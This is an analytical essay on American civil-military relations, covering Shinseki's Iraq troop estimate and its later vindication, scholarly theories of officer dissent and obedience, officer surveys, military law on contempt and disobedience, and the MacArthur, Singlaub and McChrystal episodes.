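Rumsfeld did fire White that spring. About a week after Shinseki testified, White was due before the same committee, and Levin warned him that he would ask the same question. "You're going to get the same answer," White told him. On a Friday afternoon in late April, Rumsfeld called White in and, with Wolfowitz standing there, told him he was being replaced. White linked his firing to his support for Shinseki, saying that the two of them were "not on the team". But he had also fought for Crusader, and he said that in Rumsfeld's place he would have fired himself. Although White was a retired general, he was serving as a civilian appointee, and a president's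 appointees have much less claim than a service chief to keep their jobs while contradicting the administration.

Contrary to legend, the administration did not boycott Shinseki's farewell ceremony. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Recognizing General Eric Shinseki on His Retirement as Army Chief of Staff* (2003), Shinseki thanked General Richard Myers, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the heads of the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps for coming. He also thanked Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, the secretary of the Air Force, the acting secretary of the Army and several senators and representatives. White attended too, and Shinseki gave him some of the speech's warmest words. The Washington Times (2003) reported that its sources saw no senior official there from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which one guest called "the ultimate snub". Rumsfeld was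 traveling in Europe.

Rumsfeld may not have been invited to Shinseki's retirement ceremony. Di Rita writes that the retiring officer decides who takes part and that Shinseki did not ask the secretary to speak or attend. HuffPost's *Unknown Unknowns* cites the reporter Jamie McIntyre, who said that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz asked to speak and that Shinseki's side refused them twice. If McIntyre is right, Shinseki's side snubbed Rumsfeld, rather than the other way around. Within days of the ceremony, Rumsfeld publicly praised Shinseki for helping to transform the Army.

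In the speech, Shinseki answered his critics without naming them. He said that suggesting the Army did not understand civilian control was "just not helpful" and "isn't true". He also warned against "the 12-division strategy for a 10-division army". He had made the same argument to the Senate in February, but this time his audience included the press.

### Later verdicts

The most important endorsement came from General John Abizaid, who had succeeded Franks at Central Command and was then running the war. On November 15, 2006, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "General Shinseki was right". People often leave out the rest of the sentence, which the Honolulu Advertiser quoted. In it, Abizaid said that larger international, American and Iraqi contributions should all have been available immediately after the main fighting. He was agreeing that the total had been too small, but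 he did not say how large the American share should have been.

At the same hearing in 2006, Senator Lindsey Graham asked General Abizaid whether more American troops were needed to quell the violence, and Abizaid said no, according to PBS's *General Abizaid Speaks Against Setting Firm Timetable for Iraq Withdrawal*. Two months later, President Bush ordered the surge. A general could think Shinseki had been right about 2003 and still oppose reinforcements in 2006, when Iraq had more soldiers of its own and the war had changed.

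*After Saddam* (2008), a study by RAND, a research organization that works extensively for the Pentagon, found that officials had relied on optimistic assumptions about postwar Iraq and had not prepared for being wrong. The Army's history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), concluded that commanders never had enough troops to defeat the Sunni insurgency and the Iranian-backed Shia militias at the same time. Both findings support Shinseki's view over Wolfowitz's, though neither proves that several hundred thousand American troops would have kept the peace.

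Rumsfeld conceded much less. In his memoir he wrote that it was "conceivable" that several thousand more troops in Baghdad would have helped, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In his memoir, Donald Rumsfeld admits five mistakes, sort of*. He was still annoyed with Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, for not recommending more troops until he was about to leave.

Di Rita defends the original plan by citing later troop levels. American forces settled at 150,000 to 160,000 after the invasion, later fell to about 135,000, and reached only 165,000 in the surge. He says nobody ever recommended doubling them, and he concludes that Franks, Abizaid and the other commanders were closer to the right number than Shinseki. This treats the number of troops the United States sent as evidence of the number it needed, which is the point in dispute. Commanders also knew how few soldiers the Army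 had to spare, and had little reason to ask for 300,000 they could not get. The surge does give Di Rita's argument some support, because violence fell sharply after it with a force much nearer his range than Shinseki's, although new tactics, larger Iraqi forces and Sunni tribes that changed sides also contributed.

### What he said in private

Di Rita's most serious charge is about the advice Shinseki gave before the hearing. Franks and his staff presented the war plan to the Joint Chiefs, and according to Di Rita there is "no record of Shinseki having objected". At least once, Bush asked each of the chiefs at the White House whether the plan was adequate to its objectives, and each said it was.

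If this is accurate, Shinseki passed up his best chance to change the plan. He could have sent a dissent through the Chairman or given Bush a different answer. Raising his doubts privately with the president months before the war could have made a difference, but raising them in a Senate hearing three weeks before the invasion mostly made news.

White, who was close to Shinseki, partly confirmed the account. He said they both worried that the invasion force was too small but ultimately had to accept the judgment of the combatant commander, Franks, who was satisfied with it. Shinseki took the same position at the hearing when he tried to leave the number to the commander. This is a defensible reading of a service chief's job, but it meant that the officer who knew most about occupations deferred to one who was focused on the invasion.

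The Army argued about the size of the invasion force and won much of that argument. According to Brookings' *History will credit Shinseki*, rumor had it that early plans from Pentagon civilians included an invasion with only 50,000 troops, and the Army helped talk Rumsfeld out of it. The force grew to about 250,000. Both the Army and Rumsfeld would have preferred more than 300,000, but Rumsfeld settled for less after Turkey refused to let American troops cross its territory. The available evidence does not show that Shinseki pressed the separate question of the occupation in the same way.

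Bush's question, as Di Rita reports it, may not have distinguished between defeating Saddam's army and dealing with the aftermath. A chief could honestly call the plan adequate for the invasion and still expect trouble afterward. But a chief who expected trouble on that scale should have said so without being asked. Shinseki has said very little in public about his private advice, so the case against him rests mainly on a Rumsfeld aide's word and the lack of a written objection.

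It is even harder to tell whether Shinseki's treatment silenced other officers. The Pentagon's top two civilians had contradicted a four-star general within two days of his answer, and officers who heard the false story that he had been fired for it could have concluded that speaking candidly was risky. But much of the argument over the invasion force took place in 2002, so a rebuke in February 2003 cannot explain anyone's silence then, though the leak of Keane's name might.

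The years after the invasion are the better test of whether officers were afraid to speak candidly, and the evidence from them is mixed. Di Rita's observation that nobody recommended doubling the force is consistent with fear, but also with commanders sincerely thinking that more Americans would provoke more resistance. The generals who attacked Rumsfeld in 2006 had already retired, and Abizaid endorsed Shinseki's view a week after Bush announced that Rumsfeld was leaving.

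## Theories of what officers owe when they disagree

General Shinseki worried that the invasion force for Iraq was too small, but he accepted the combatant commander's judgment. Whether he showed proper deference or failed in his duty depends on what officers owe civilian leaders who have chosen a plan the officers think is bad. Scholars have argued about that question since the 1950s.

A simple case makes the theories easier to compare. A president orders a general to stabilize a foreign province with 20,000 troops. The general says the job needs 60,000, and she expects the smaller force to fail and lose many soldiers. The president hears her out and repeats the order, which is lawful.

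### Huntington's separate military sphere

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington set out the theory that most officers learn. In his theory, civilians decide whom to fight and when, how much to spend and which weapons to buy, and officers decide how to fight. In the article that the National Defense University assigns, Feaver and Kohn quote a journalist's version, in which civilians choose the destination but "leave the driving to us".

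In the arrangement Huntington called "objective control", civilians give officers broad autonomy in military matters. In return, officers develop expertise, hold one another accountable and stay out of politics.

Huntington argued that a general who disagrees with an order should state her objection and then obey. He wrote that an officer who receives a legal order "does not hesitate, he does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly". He applied this even to a war that the officer expects to end in national disaster. He did allow disobedience when a politician gives a militarily absurd order on a purely military matter, such as whether a battalion in combat should advance or retreat.

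The figure of 20,000 troops is hard to place on either side of that line. It looks like a military question, but the president may have chosen it because Congress will not pay for more, or because a larger force would look like an occupation. Under Huntington's theory, the general should probably obey, since the order has political implications. But the theory works best when military and political matters are easy to separate, and here they are not.

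In The Strategy Bridge, Golby makes a different criticism, that Huntington got cause and effect backward. Golby believes officers should earn autonomy by showing competence and character, but in Huntington's theory civilians grant it first and hope that officers will then behave professionally. Golby thinks this has taught generations of officers to feel entitled to autonomy. He describes whispered claims that the United States would have won in Iraq and Afghanistan if civilians had stayed out of the way.

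### Janowitz and Cohen

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, replied to Huntington that civilian and military matters overlap too much to separate cleanly. Huntington wanted civilian society to accept more of the military's values, while Janowitz wanted the military to adjust its idea of its role to the society it serves.

Janowitz gives the general less definite guidance. She cannot dismiss the president's reasons as "politics", because the politics will partly determine whether the mission works. She should understand why 60,000 foreign troops might turn the province against them. Understanding this may change her own estimate, but she still obeys if it doesn't.

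Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that wartime leaders including Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau and Winston Churchill succeeded because they meddled in military affairs. In what he called an "unequal dialogue", civilians may question anything, officers answer frankly, and the civilians decide. The questioning continues as circumstances change, to keep the fighting tied to its political purpose.

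Cohen's president would therefore ask the general how she arrived at 60,000, which tasks need the most soldiers, and what she could do with 30,000. The conversation would continue after the order. If the first three months go badly, she should report it and the president should ask why. This differs from reopening the old argument every week because she is bringing new facts.

Cohen's evidence is stronger for the claim that intervention can work than for the claim that it usually does. Milburn, a Marine officer who defends disobedience, objects that Cohen's book rests on four unusually gifted statesmen, and that most presidents are not as capable as Lincoln. The National Defense University's introduction to Cohen says that nearly every president since the founding, with the possible exception of Woodrow Wilson, has declined to leave a war to the generals. It also says that close direction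 during the Cold War had "inconsistent results".

### Feaver's right to be wrong

Feaver, who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, argues that a general must carry out an order even if she is right that it will fail. She must leave it to the voters to punish the president for the mistake.

Feaver also abandons the idea of a fixed military sphere. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, he writes that new weapons and doctrines keep erasing the old boundaries, and that civilians decide where to draw new ones. A president who leaves tactics to the generals in one war can choose individual targets in the next. Golby had tried to restore a boundary by arguing that officers are the experts on whether a plan is feasible and civilians on its purpose. Feaver was not persuaded, though both would tell a general to do the same thing.

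Civilians' right to be wrong comes with duties. Feaver says they must listen to unwelcome advice and not misrepresent it in public. Kohn adds that the military can be "dead wrong" about military affairs too, which is a reason for officers to be modest. The general's figure of 60,000 is a forecast, and she may have missed something.

In his rules for senior officers, which the National Defense University assigns, Kohn tells them to do what is morally and professionally right and not to let civilians force them to do otherwise. In the same rule, he tells them to warn civilians about a mistake and then "leave it at that". It is hard to see how an officer could always follow both parts. Kohn seems to mean the first part as a standard for an officer's own conduct and advice, because he also says that officers lack the experience and perspective to judge a policy's full consequences.

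### When officers work and when they shirk

Feaver also wanted to explain what officers actually do. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he used a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, who knows more about the work and may want a different result. Civilians are the principal, and officers are the agent.

Civilians first choose how closely to monitor officers. They can demand frequent reports, send inspectors and restrict what commanders may do without permission, but these measures take time and breed resentment. Officers then choose whether to work or shirk. Working means doing the task as the civilians would want if they knew everything the officers know. Shirking is any departure from that, including delay, leaks and slanted advice, even if the officer puts in great effort.

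In a simple version of the model, an officer shirks if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general could quietly delay the deployment until the president gives up or sends more troops. That outcome is worth 10 points to her, and losing her job would be a loss of 30. If the president monitors loosely, the chance of detection is 20 percent, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 30, or 6 points. The gain is larger than the expected penalty, so she shirks. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

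| Situation | Gain from shirking | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose monitoring | 10 | 20% | 30 | 6 | Shirk |
| Close monitoring | 10 | 60% | 30 | 18 | Work |
| Close monitoring, but the president is reluctant to punish her | 10 | 60% | 12 | 7.2 | Shirk |
| Loose monitoring, and she only mildly dislikes the plan | 4 | 20% | 30 | 6 | Work |

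The president also has to decide whether to monitor the general closely. Suppose the president loses 12 points if she shirks and 5 points by monitoring her closely. If she strongly opposes the plan but fears for her job, close monitoring is worthwhile because the president loses 5 points instead of 12. If she is too popular to fire, she delays anyway, so the president loses 17 points in total and would do better not to monitor her closely.

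If an officer only mildly dislikes the plan, the president loses nothing by monitoring her loosely. This is Huntington's arrangement, in which civilians grant officers autonomy and officers obey. In the model, it works when the two already want nearly the same thing. An officer who expects a plan to fail wants something quite different, so the arrangement is least reliable when the disagreement is most serious.

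Feaver used the model to explain why relations got worse in the 1990s. Officers and civilians disagreed more after the Cold War, and officers had less reason to expect punishment, so they shirked more even though civilians were watching closely.

The model is for predicting behavior, not judging it. A general who delays is shirking whether she does it to save her soldiers or to protect a budget. An officer's sense of duty can be added as a penalty she bears even if nobody finds out. If deceiving the president would lower the general's self-respect by 5 points, the total in the first row rises from 6 to 11, and she works.

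It can also be hard to tell whether an officer is shirking. Maurer's *Paved with Good Intentions* discusses Jeffrey Donnithorne's finding that each service interprets civilian direction through its own culture. A service may seem to the White House to be resisting when it is doing what it believes the task requires. If a general stalls and the mission fails, nobody will know whether her stalling or the president's plan was to blame. Voters then cannot judge the president by the result, although their power to do so was Feaver's reason for officers to obey.

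### Milburn's case for disobedience

The best-known argument on the other side is *Breaking Ranks* (2010) by Andrew Milburn, then a Marine lieutenant colonel. Milburn claims that an officer must sometimes disobey a lawful order. He calls an order immoral if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or the officer's subordinates "in a manner not clearly outweighed by its likely benefits".

This definition is broad enough to cover the general's case. If she expects to lose many soldiers for nothing, the order is immoral by Milburn's test, and she has a duty to refuse it.

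Milburn bases the duty partly on the officer's oath, which does not mention obedience, and on the services' ethical codes, which emphasize integrity and moral courage. Dunlap's reading of the oath and commission answers much of this argument. Milburn's stronger argument is that elections, Congress and the courts may all act too late to prevent a disaster that an officer can see coming. Feaver's reply, which Milburn quotes, is that in a democracy the military is not responsible for making sure politicians do their jobs. Milburn thinks this makes little sense when no one else can act in time.

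One of Milburn's main examples is the American occupation authority's decision in May 2003 to disband Iraq's security forces and purge members of Saddam Hussein's party. He argues that commanders would have been justified in refusing if a reasonable person could have predicted the results. That is a large assumption, and he acknowledges making it for the sake of argument. His other main example is the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, where the Supreme Court later found that the government had violated the Geneva Conventions and the Constitution. This example does little to support his case, because the orders turned out to be unlawful.

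Milburn argues that a general who intends to disobey an order should dispute it first, perhaps by asking to see the president or the Senate Armed Services Committee. If that fails, she should refuse openly and accept the consequences. She may resign and then speak to the press, but she may not "slow-roll" the order, which is officers' term for pretending to comply while slowing things down.

Some of Milburn's colleagues disagreed with him. In January 2010 he surveyed 20 students at the Marine Corps War College, and all of them said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances. One cited the prospect of "mission failure" as a reason. A third preferred indirect methods, including leaks and slow-rolling, arguing that an officer who resigns may feel better without changing anything. Milburn answered that slow-rolling is deceptive, and that an officer who might be wrong should at least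 act openly.

Milburn argued against slow-rolling by imagining a service chief who drags his feet on letting gay people serve openly while the other services carry out the change and prove that it works. The argument is good, but it also weakens Milburn's own position, because a chief who sincerely expected the change to do serious harm could have refused it openly under his test and would have been just as wrong. General Amos handled the problem better by opposing the change and then telling the Marines to carry it out.

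Lieutenant Colonel Paul Yingling, whom Milburn had cited approvingly for his criticism of Congress, wrote one of the replies. In *Breaking Ranks?*, Yingling (2010) argued that no other liberty is safe for long unless the armed forces stay strictly subordinate to civilians. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* presented Milburn's essay as a further worry for people already concerned about military pressure on President Obama over Afghanistan.

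Milburn repeated his view in War on the Rocks in 2019, after reports that the White House had wanted the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* kept out of President Trump's sight during a visit to Japan. He was most disturbed that someone in uniform had complied. He argued that officers keep some moral autonomy between receiving an order and carrying it out, and that the obligation to use it grows with rank. A later article in War on the Rocks placed something like this view at one extreme of the debate, where officers give up no moral agency and judge every order individually. The article also noted that armed forces depend on orders being carried out reliably.

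Milburn expects few officers to abuse this freedom, because generals will not give up their careers lightly. That would discourage insincere refusals, but the general in the example could be sincere and still have the wrong number. When an officer merely expects a plan to fail, the possibility of such a mistake seems a good enough reason to prefer Feaver's answer, especially since she can still tell Congress what she thinks if it asks.

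Some writers would use the law to limit disobedience. Maurer (2025) discusses a "duty to defy" within a limited safe-harbor statute, a law that protects people who meet its conditions.

### Snider's narrower exception

Don Snider, a retired Army officer and scholar of the military profession, allows officers much less room to dissent than Milburn does. He starts from trust, and holds that officers do not become professionals just by calling themselves that. In a 2008 article on the retired generals who had attacked the conduct of the Iraq war, he asked whether the profession should accept such dissent. He wanted a dissenter to consider how grave the issue is for the nation, whether it falls within military expertise, what the dissenter stands to lose, whether the timing is right, and whether the act fits the dissenter's record.

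The general could meet several of these tests, since the stakes are high, troop numbers are within her expertise, and she would be giving up her career. Snider, James Dubik and James Burk have argued that an officer might properly resign in protest in limited circumstances. Their position might allow her to resign, but not to stay and obstruct the plan.

As Feaver describes it, Golby replies that the zone may exist in theory but disappears in practice, because he could not find a plausible real case that met the conditions. Golby would rather ask whether the officer gave candid advice before the decision. Feaver mostly agrees, but he asks what officers should do when civilians want them to trim their advice, a problem neither of them solves. A president has a much better claim to a general's obedience if he heard her objection and overruled it than if he made sure never to hear it.

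### What officers themselves believe

In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of scholars from three North Carolina universities, ran a survey on relations between the military and civilians. *The Gap*, by Feaver and Kohn, who directed the project, reports that it surveyed about 4,900 people, including officers marked for advancement, influential civilians and members of the general public. Most of the officers were studying at staff and war colleges or in the course for new generals and admirals. The project also surveyed cadets, but Kohn leaves them out of his figures for officers.

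One question asked what military leaders should do while civilians are deciding whether to use force. For each of several issues, respondents could say that the leaders should be neutral, advise, advocate or insist. At least 50 percent of the active-duty officers chose "insist" on each of four issues:

- setting the rules of engagement, which say when troops may fire
- making sure that the political and military goals are clear
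- developing an exit strategy
- deciding what kinds of units to send

Kohn says that "insist" in the questionnaire definitely meant trying to compel civilians to accept the military's recommendation. He and Feaver concluded that many officers did not fully accept civilians' right to be wrong. Many of the officers they briefed disputed this, but some cited a common misreading of McMaster's book on Vietnam, which tends to support Kohn's interpretation.

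But the four issues are not equally worrying. Huntington would have let officers choose the units, so an officer who insists on that choice may simply have learned the standard theory. Goals and exit strategies are much more central to what civilians decide. An officer might, however, "insist" on clear goals only by asking repeatedly what the mission is for, which is reasonable.

Cohen took the findings seriously. In *Why the Gap Matters*, published in The National Interest, he complained that most policymakers and senior officers had greeted them with irritation or "hasty dismissal".

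Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports the most relevant recent survey of officers, conducted from August 2020 to May 2021. It covered 221 officers at three of the five war colleges, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels with about 20 years of service. Just over 87 percent agreed that senior officers can sometimes disobey a lawful but "immoral or unwise" order and still be loyal to a higher good. About 35 percent said they would support slow-rolling an immoral order, and roughly 15 percent were inclined to disobey it and then resign publicly or wait for the president to fire them.

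The 87 percent figure probably overstates support for disobeying an order that is only unwise. The matching questionnaire item is about orders the officer perceives as immoral, and it opens with a remark by General Milley in favor of "disciplined disobedience". A top general's endorsement is likely to push officers toward agreeing.

Another question, closer to the general's problem, describes an unnecessary war with unachievable aims, which the officer expects to kill about 4,000 American service members and cost $1 trillion. Thirty-six percent of respondents said they were likely or very likely to resign, and another 24 percent put the chance at even. But the instructions were to assume high confidence that their assessment was correct. In practice, officers cannot assume that, and their fallibility is one of the main reasons for telling them to obey.

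The sample has problems too. Only 18.4 percent of the students at the three colleges took part, and officers with strong views about disobedience may have been more likely to answer. About 74 percent of the respondents were in the Army. The survey also can't show whether attitudes have changed since the 1990s, because its questions were mostly about resisting a decision already made, while the Triangle Institute asked about pressing civilians before a decision.

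Newer surveys of cadets and troops add little on this point. In Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020), Golby was not surprised that a minority of cadets had a mixed view of the norms, given how polarized the country was. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty* (2025) covered a University of Massachusetts survey that asked US troops about illegal orders. The wording affected their answers. Their willingness to disobey rose by 8 percentage points when the researchers reminded them that shooting civilians violates international law.

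Americans have become more willing to let the military decide whether to use force. The share who agreed that civilians should have the final say fell from 53 percent in the Triangle Institute's survey to 43 percent in 2021, according to War on the Rocks. This shift probably lowers the penalty a general would expect for resisting a president's plan.

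## Where dissent becomes insubordination

People usually call a general insubordinate for publicly opposing the president's policy. Military law punishes a much narrower range of conduct, and presidents have removed generals over remarks that probably broke no law.

### What military law punishes

The Uniform Code of Military Justice has separate articles for contempt and disobedience.

To prove contempt under Article 88, according to the Department of Defense's manual for courts-martial, prosecutors must show that a commissioned officer used contemptuous words against an official or legislature on the article's list, and that someone else learned of the words. Whether the words were true does not matter. But an officer may criticize a president's policy in a political discussion, however emphatically, if the criticism is not personally contemptuous. Prosecutors should not ordinarily charge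 opinions given in a purely private conversation. An officer who insults a single senator does not violate the article, because "Congress" there means the institution and not its members.

Prosecutions for contempt are rare. *Article 88* (Wigglesworth, 2014) cites a 1999 article that found only one known court-martial for contempt since 1950. The defendant, an Army lieutenant named Howe, had carried a sign accusing President Lyndon Johnson of "fascist aggression" at an antiwar demonstration while off duty and in civilian clothes. The Army found out because a gas station attendant noticed the sign and an Army sticker on his car. At least one more officer has been convicted since then, Marine lieutenant colonel Stuart Scheller, who pleaded guilty in 2021 to contempt and several other offenses after posting videos about the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

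Commanders can also punish contempt without a trial. Early in Bill Clinton's presidency, an Air Force general called the president "womanizing" and "draft-dodging" in a banquet speech. The Air Force fined and reprimanded the general and made him retire early.

Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes willful disobedience of a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. Article 92 punishes dereliction of duty and failure to obey lawful orders and regulations. A president is not a commissioned officer, so prosecutors would probably have to use Article 92 against a general who directly defied one. Article 91, which has "insubordinate conduct" in its title, applies only to warrant officers and enlisted members, not to generals.

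None of these articles makes it a crime to tell a senator, or even a newspaper, that the president's plan is bad. A general who does so may still break the law by disobeying an order or regulation about public statements, or by revealing secrets. Otherwise, the limits come from the profession's norms and from how much dissent the president will tolerate.

### The standards in the 2022 open letter

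The best-known recent statement of those norms is the 2022 open letter by former defense secretaries and Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs in War on the Rocks. CNAS's *Let’s Stop Being Cavalier about Civilian Control of the Military* (2022) describes it as the first joint statement on the subject by such a group. The National Defense University includes the letter in its readings for new generals and admirals.

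The signers give officers considerable room to question and advise before a decision. Officers owe the president their views, including on the consequences of an order. They strengthen civilian control when they ask for clarification, ask about second- and third-order effects, and propose alternatives that nobody has considered. An officer who keeps asking what happens after the bombing stops is therefore doing the job, even if the question is unwelcome.

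Civilian leaders, in turn, should give the military "ample opportunity to express their doubts in appropriate venues", and they must take responsibility for the consequences of their orders. Both civilians and officers should describe military advice accurately in public. The signers wrote this a year after President Biden's disputed account of his generals' advice on Afghanistan, though they did not mention it.

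Officers must carry out legal orders and keep the military out of partisan politics. They must also accept limits on publicly expressing their private views, even though such limits would be unconstitutional if applied to other citizens.

The letter helps much less with the cases people argue about. It does not define an "appropriate venue" or discuss leaks, slow-rolling or resignation. A general invited to speak at a research institute while the president is still deciding would find little guidance in it on what to say.

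### A scale of dissent

In such cases, it helps to ask whether the civilians had already decided, who asked for the officer's view, who heard it, and whether the officer still carried out the decision. The table applies these four questions to eight acts, ordered roughly from least to most contested.

| Act | Decision already made? | Who asked? | Who hears it? | Does the officer carry out the decision? |
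|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Usually not | Civilian leaders, or nobody | Civilian leaders | Yes |
| Recorded dissent | Usually not | Civilian leaders, or nobody | Civilian leaders, and later historians | Yes |
| Answering a legislator | Often | A legislator | Congress, and usually the public | Yes |
| Volunteering a view | Either | Nobody with authority | An audience the officer chose | Yes |
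| Leaking | Often not | A reporter, or nobody | The public, without the officer's name | Usually |
| Campaigning in public | Either | Nobody with authority | As many people as possible | Usually |
| Delaying execution | Yes | Nobody | Nobody, if it works | Only in appearance |
| Refusing | Yes | Nobody | Superiors, and often the public | No |

A written dissent reaches the same people as a private objection, but it lasts and can leak. Karl Eikenberry, a retired general who was the US ambassador in Kabul, wrote a classified cable criticizing General Stanley McChrystal's strategy, and someone later leaked it to *The New York Times*. In *The Runaway General*, Hastings (2010) quotes McChrystal's complaint that Eikenberry had written it to cover "his flank for the history books". Some officials do write memos for that reason, but Eikenberry's doubts had reached the White House in time to inform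 Obama's decision.

Admiral Denfeld in 1949 and General Shinseki in 2003 both answered legislators' questions. Doing so has a firmer constitutional basis than any other form of public dissent, though Denfeld still lost his job.

When an officer volunteers a view, choosing the audience and the moment, civilians reasonably start to ask about motives. The exception is a member of the Joint Chiefs who uses the legal right to make recommendations to Congress.

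Leaks are worse than open criticism in one way, because nobody can question an anonymous officer about the reasoning. Civilians leak too. In November 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he was "appalled" by leaks about the Afghanistan review, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gates “Appalled” by Admin Leaks on Afghan War* (2009). That week administration sources had disclosed Eikenberry's warning against sending more troops, which hurt McChrystal's case for sending them.

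The order of the last two acts, delay and open refusal, is open to argument. Delay is a form of what Peter Feaver calls shirking, and it leaves the president believing that the order is being carried out. Andrew Milburn would put delay last because it is deceptive. If a general refuses openly, the president can replace that general the same afternoon, but the president may take months to notice a general who is stalling. Refusal is still the more direct challenge to civilian authority, since the officer claims a right to overrule the decision.

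### MacArthur's letter, 1951

General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. After China entered the war in late 1950, he wanted to expand it, but President Harry Truman wanted to limit it.

On December 5, 1950, Truman required State or Defense Department clearance for any public statement on foreign or military policy. The Joint Chiefs sent the order to MacArthur the next day. On March 20, 1951, they told him that Truman was about to announce that the United Nations was ready to discuss a settlement. Four days later, newspapers carried a statement in which MacArthur dwelt on China's military weakness and offered to meet the enemy's commander. The Joint Chiefs reminded him of the December order that same day. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President* (1951) lists these messages, which the White House released when Truman dismissed MacArthur.

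MacArthur had already written the letter for which people remember the dispute. Joseph Martin, the House Republican leader, had sent him a speech that favored using the Chinese Nationalist troops on Formosa, now Taiwan. In *Message from Douglas MacArthur to Joseph Martin*, MacArthur (1951) replied on March 20 that this idea conflicted with "neither logic nor this tradition" of meeting force with "maximum counter force". He mocked diplomats who fought communism with words, and ended, "There is no substitute for victory." Martin read the letter aloud on the House floor on April 5, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Truman removed MacArthur six days later.

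Taken alone, MacArthur's letter to Martin is hard to classify as dissent or insubordination. Martin had written first, and MacArthur replied with his honest opinion, which he said Washington already had in full. But Martin led the opposition in the House and was not asking on behalf of a committee, and the president had already chosen the other policy. MacArthur also did not ask Martin to keep the letter confidential, so he could hardly have been surprised when Martin used it. Given that MacArthur had dealt confidently with politicians and the press for years, the letter looks much more like campaigning than like answering a question.

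MacArthur's March 24 statement was the clearer offense. He made it publicly, without being asked and without clearing it as the president had ordered. It also interfered with a peace initiative that he knew was coming. Teaching American History describes the dismissal as punishment for insubordination because he had defied the order to clear his statements. On that point, the everyday charge of insubordination is close to the legal one.

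Truman didn't use the word "insubordination" when he announced MacArthur's dismissal. He said that MacArthur was "unable to give his wholehearted support" to government policy, praised "full and vigorous debate", and said that commanders must follow the policies and directives they receive. He later said more bluntly that he had fired MacArthur because the general "wouldn't respect the authority of the President", a remark quoted in Air Force Magazine's *MacArthur Warns* (2015). Truman did not accuse MacArthur of refusing a combat order, and he did not need a court-martial to relieve him.

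### Singlaub's interview, 1977

Jimmy Carter had promised during his campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. On May 19, 1977, *The Washington Post* published an interview with Major General John Singlaub, the third-ranking American general there. Singlaub said the withdrawal "will lead to war". He also said he would carry it out "with enthusiasm and a high level of professional skill", according to Time's *Armed Forces*. Carter summoned him to Washington, met him on May 21, and removed him from his post.

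Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the practical reason that Singlaub's public statements contradicted announced policy and made it difficult for Singlaub to do his job in Korea, which included negotiating with the North Koreans. Explaining where he drew the line, Brown said officers were "not only allowed, but encouraged" to express their views while the government was still determining policy, according to a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past.

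By that rule, the date of the decision matters a great deal, and *The Singlaub Affair* (Valersky, 1991), an Army War College study, reconstructs it. In March, the Joint Chiefs recommended no significant new reduction but thought that 7,000 Army positions could be cut by 1982 without seriously weakening deterrence. Carter signed the withdrawal directive on May 5, two weeks before the interview appeared.

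In late April General Bernard Rogers, the Army chief of staff, had told Singlaub at a luncheon in Korea that the decision was made and only the method remained to be settled. When Singlaub asked for the rationale, Rogers said he had been given none. Unnamed sources told the *Post* that Singlaub thought the policy was still evolving, but he later admitted knowing that the president had definitely decided.

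Singlaub also testified that he thought he was giving the reporter, John Saar, background information that would not carry his name. Saar said he had told Singlaub the interview was on the record. Even by Singlaub's account, Saar gave him a chance before publication to retract or change his words, and he did not take it. Valersky concludes that Singlaub wanted the policy changed but did not want to be so personally involved. If so, he meant to do something closer to leaking and ended up campaigning by accident.

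General John Vessey, Singlaub's commander, held similar opinions and also spoke to reporters, but he kept his command and became Chairman five years later. On April 30, before Carter had signed the directive, Vessey told a news agency that withdrawing all the ground troops would raise the possibility of war. He presented this as the view of the commander on the spot and accepted that the president's wider judgment should prevail. Vessey spoke earlier than Singlaub, made a weaker claim, and was clearer that the decision was the president's. The difference in timing matters less, though, if Rogers was right that the matter was already closed in April.

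Singlaub's remarks prompted a House subcommittee to examine the withdrawal, which Congress had never formally considered. The subcommittee called him to testify on May 25, followed by much of the chain of command. Other senior officers voiced their doubts more carefully. Rogers thought that Singlaub had ignored the measures meant to compensate for the departing troops, and the Chairman, General George Brown, testified that timely measures would assure South Korea's defense. Opposition grew, new intelligence raised the estimate of North Korea's strength, and Carter never completed the withdrawal.

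Congress could have called the same witnesses without Singlaub, and Time reported that other officers had already criticized the plan before congressional committees. This weakens the defense that he started a debate the country needed. His forecast also remains untested, since the troops stayed.

The Army gave him an equivalent post in the United States. About a year later, at Georgia Tech, he called Carter's decision not to produce the neutron bomb ridiculous and militarily unsound. Reporters were again present, and he again claimed there had been a misunderstanding about the ground rules. He retired soon afterward.

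### McChrystal in London, 2009

Obama had not yet decided how many troops to send to Afghanistan when McChrystal spoke at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London on October 1, 2009. McChrystal had joined a White House strategy meeting by video the day before.

An audience member asked McChrystal whether he would support scaling back the American presence in Afghanistan and concentrating on hunting al-Qaeda with missiles from drones. "The short answer is: no," he replied, according to *McChrystal* (2009), a blog's copy of a *New York Times* report. Vice President Biden favored a similar plan. McChrystal also said that a strategy that did not leave Afghanistan stable was "probably a short-sighted strategy".

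He was more careful than these remarks suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Defending his goals in Afghanistan* reported that he did not explicitly ask for more troops. Asked repeatedly whether the delay in Washington was hurting the war, he said he supported the debate if it would lead to a strong decision. He did not name Biden in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

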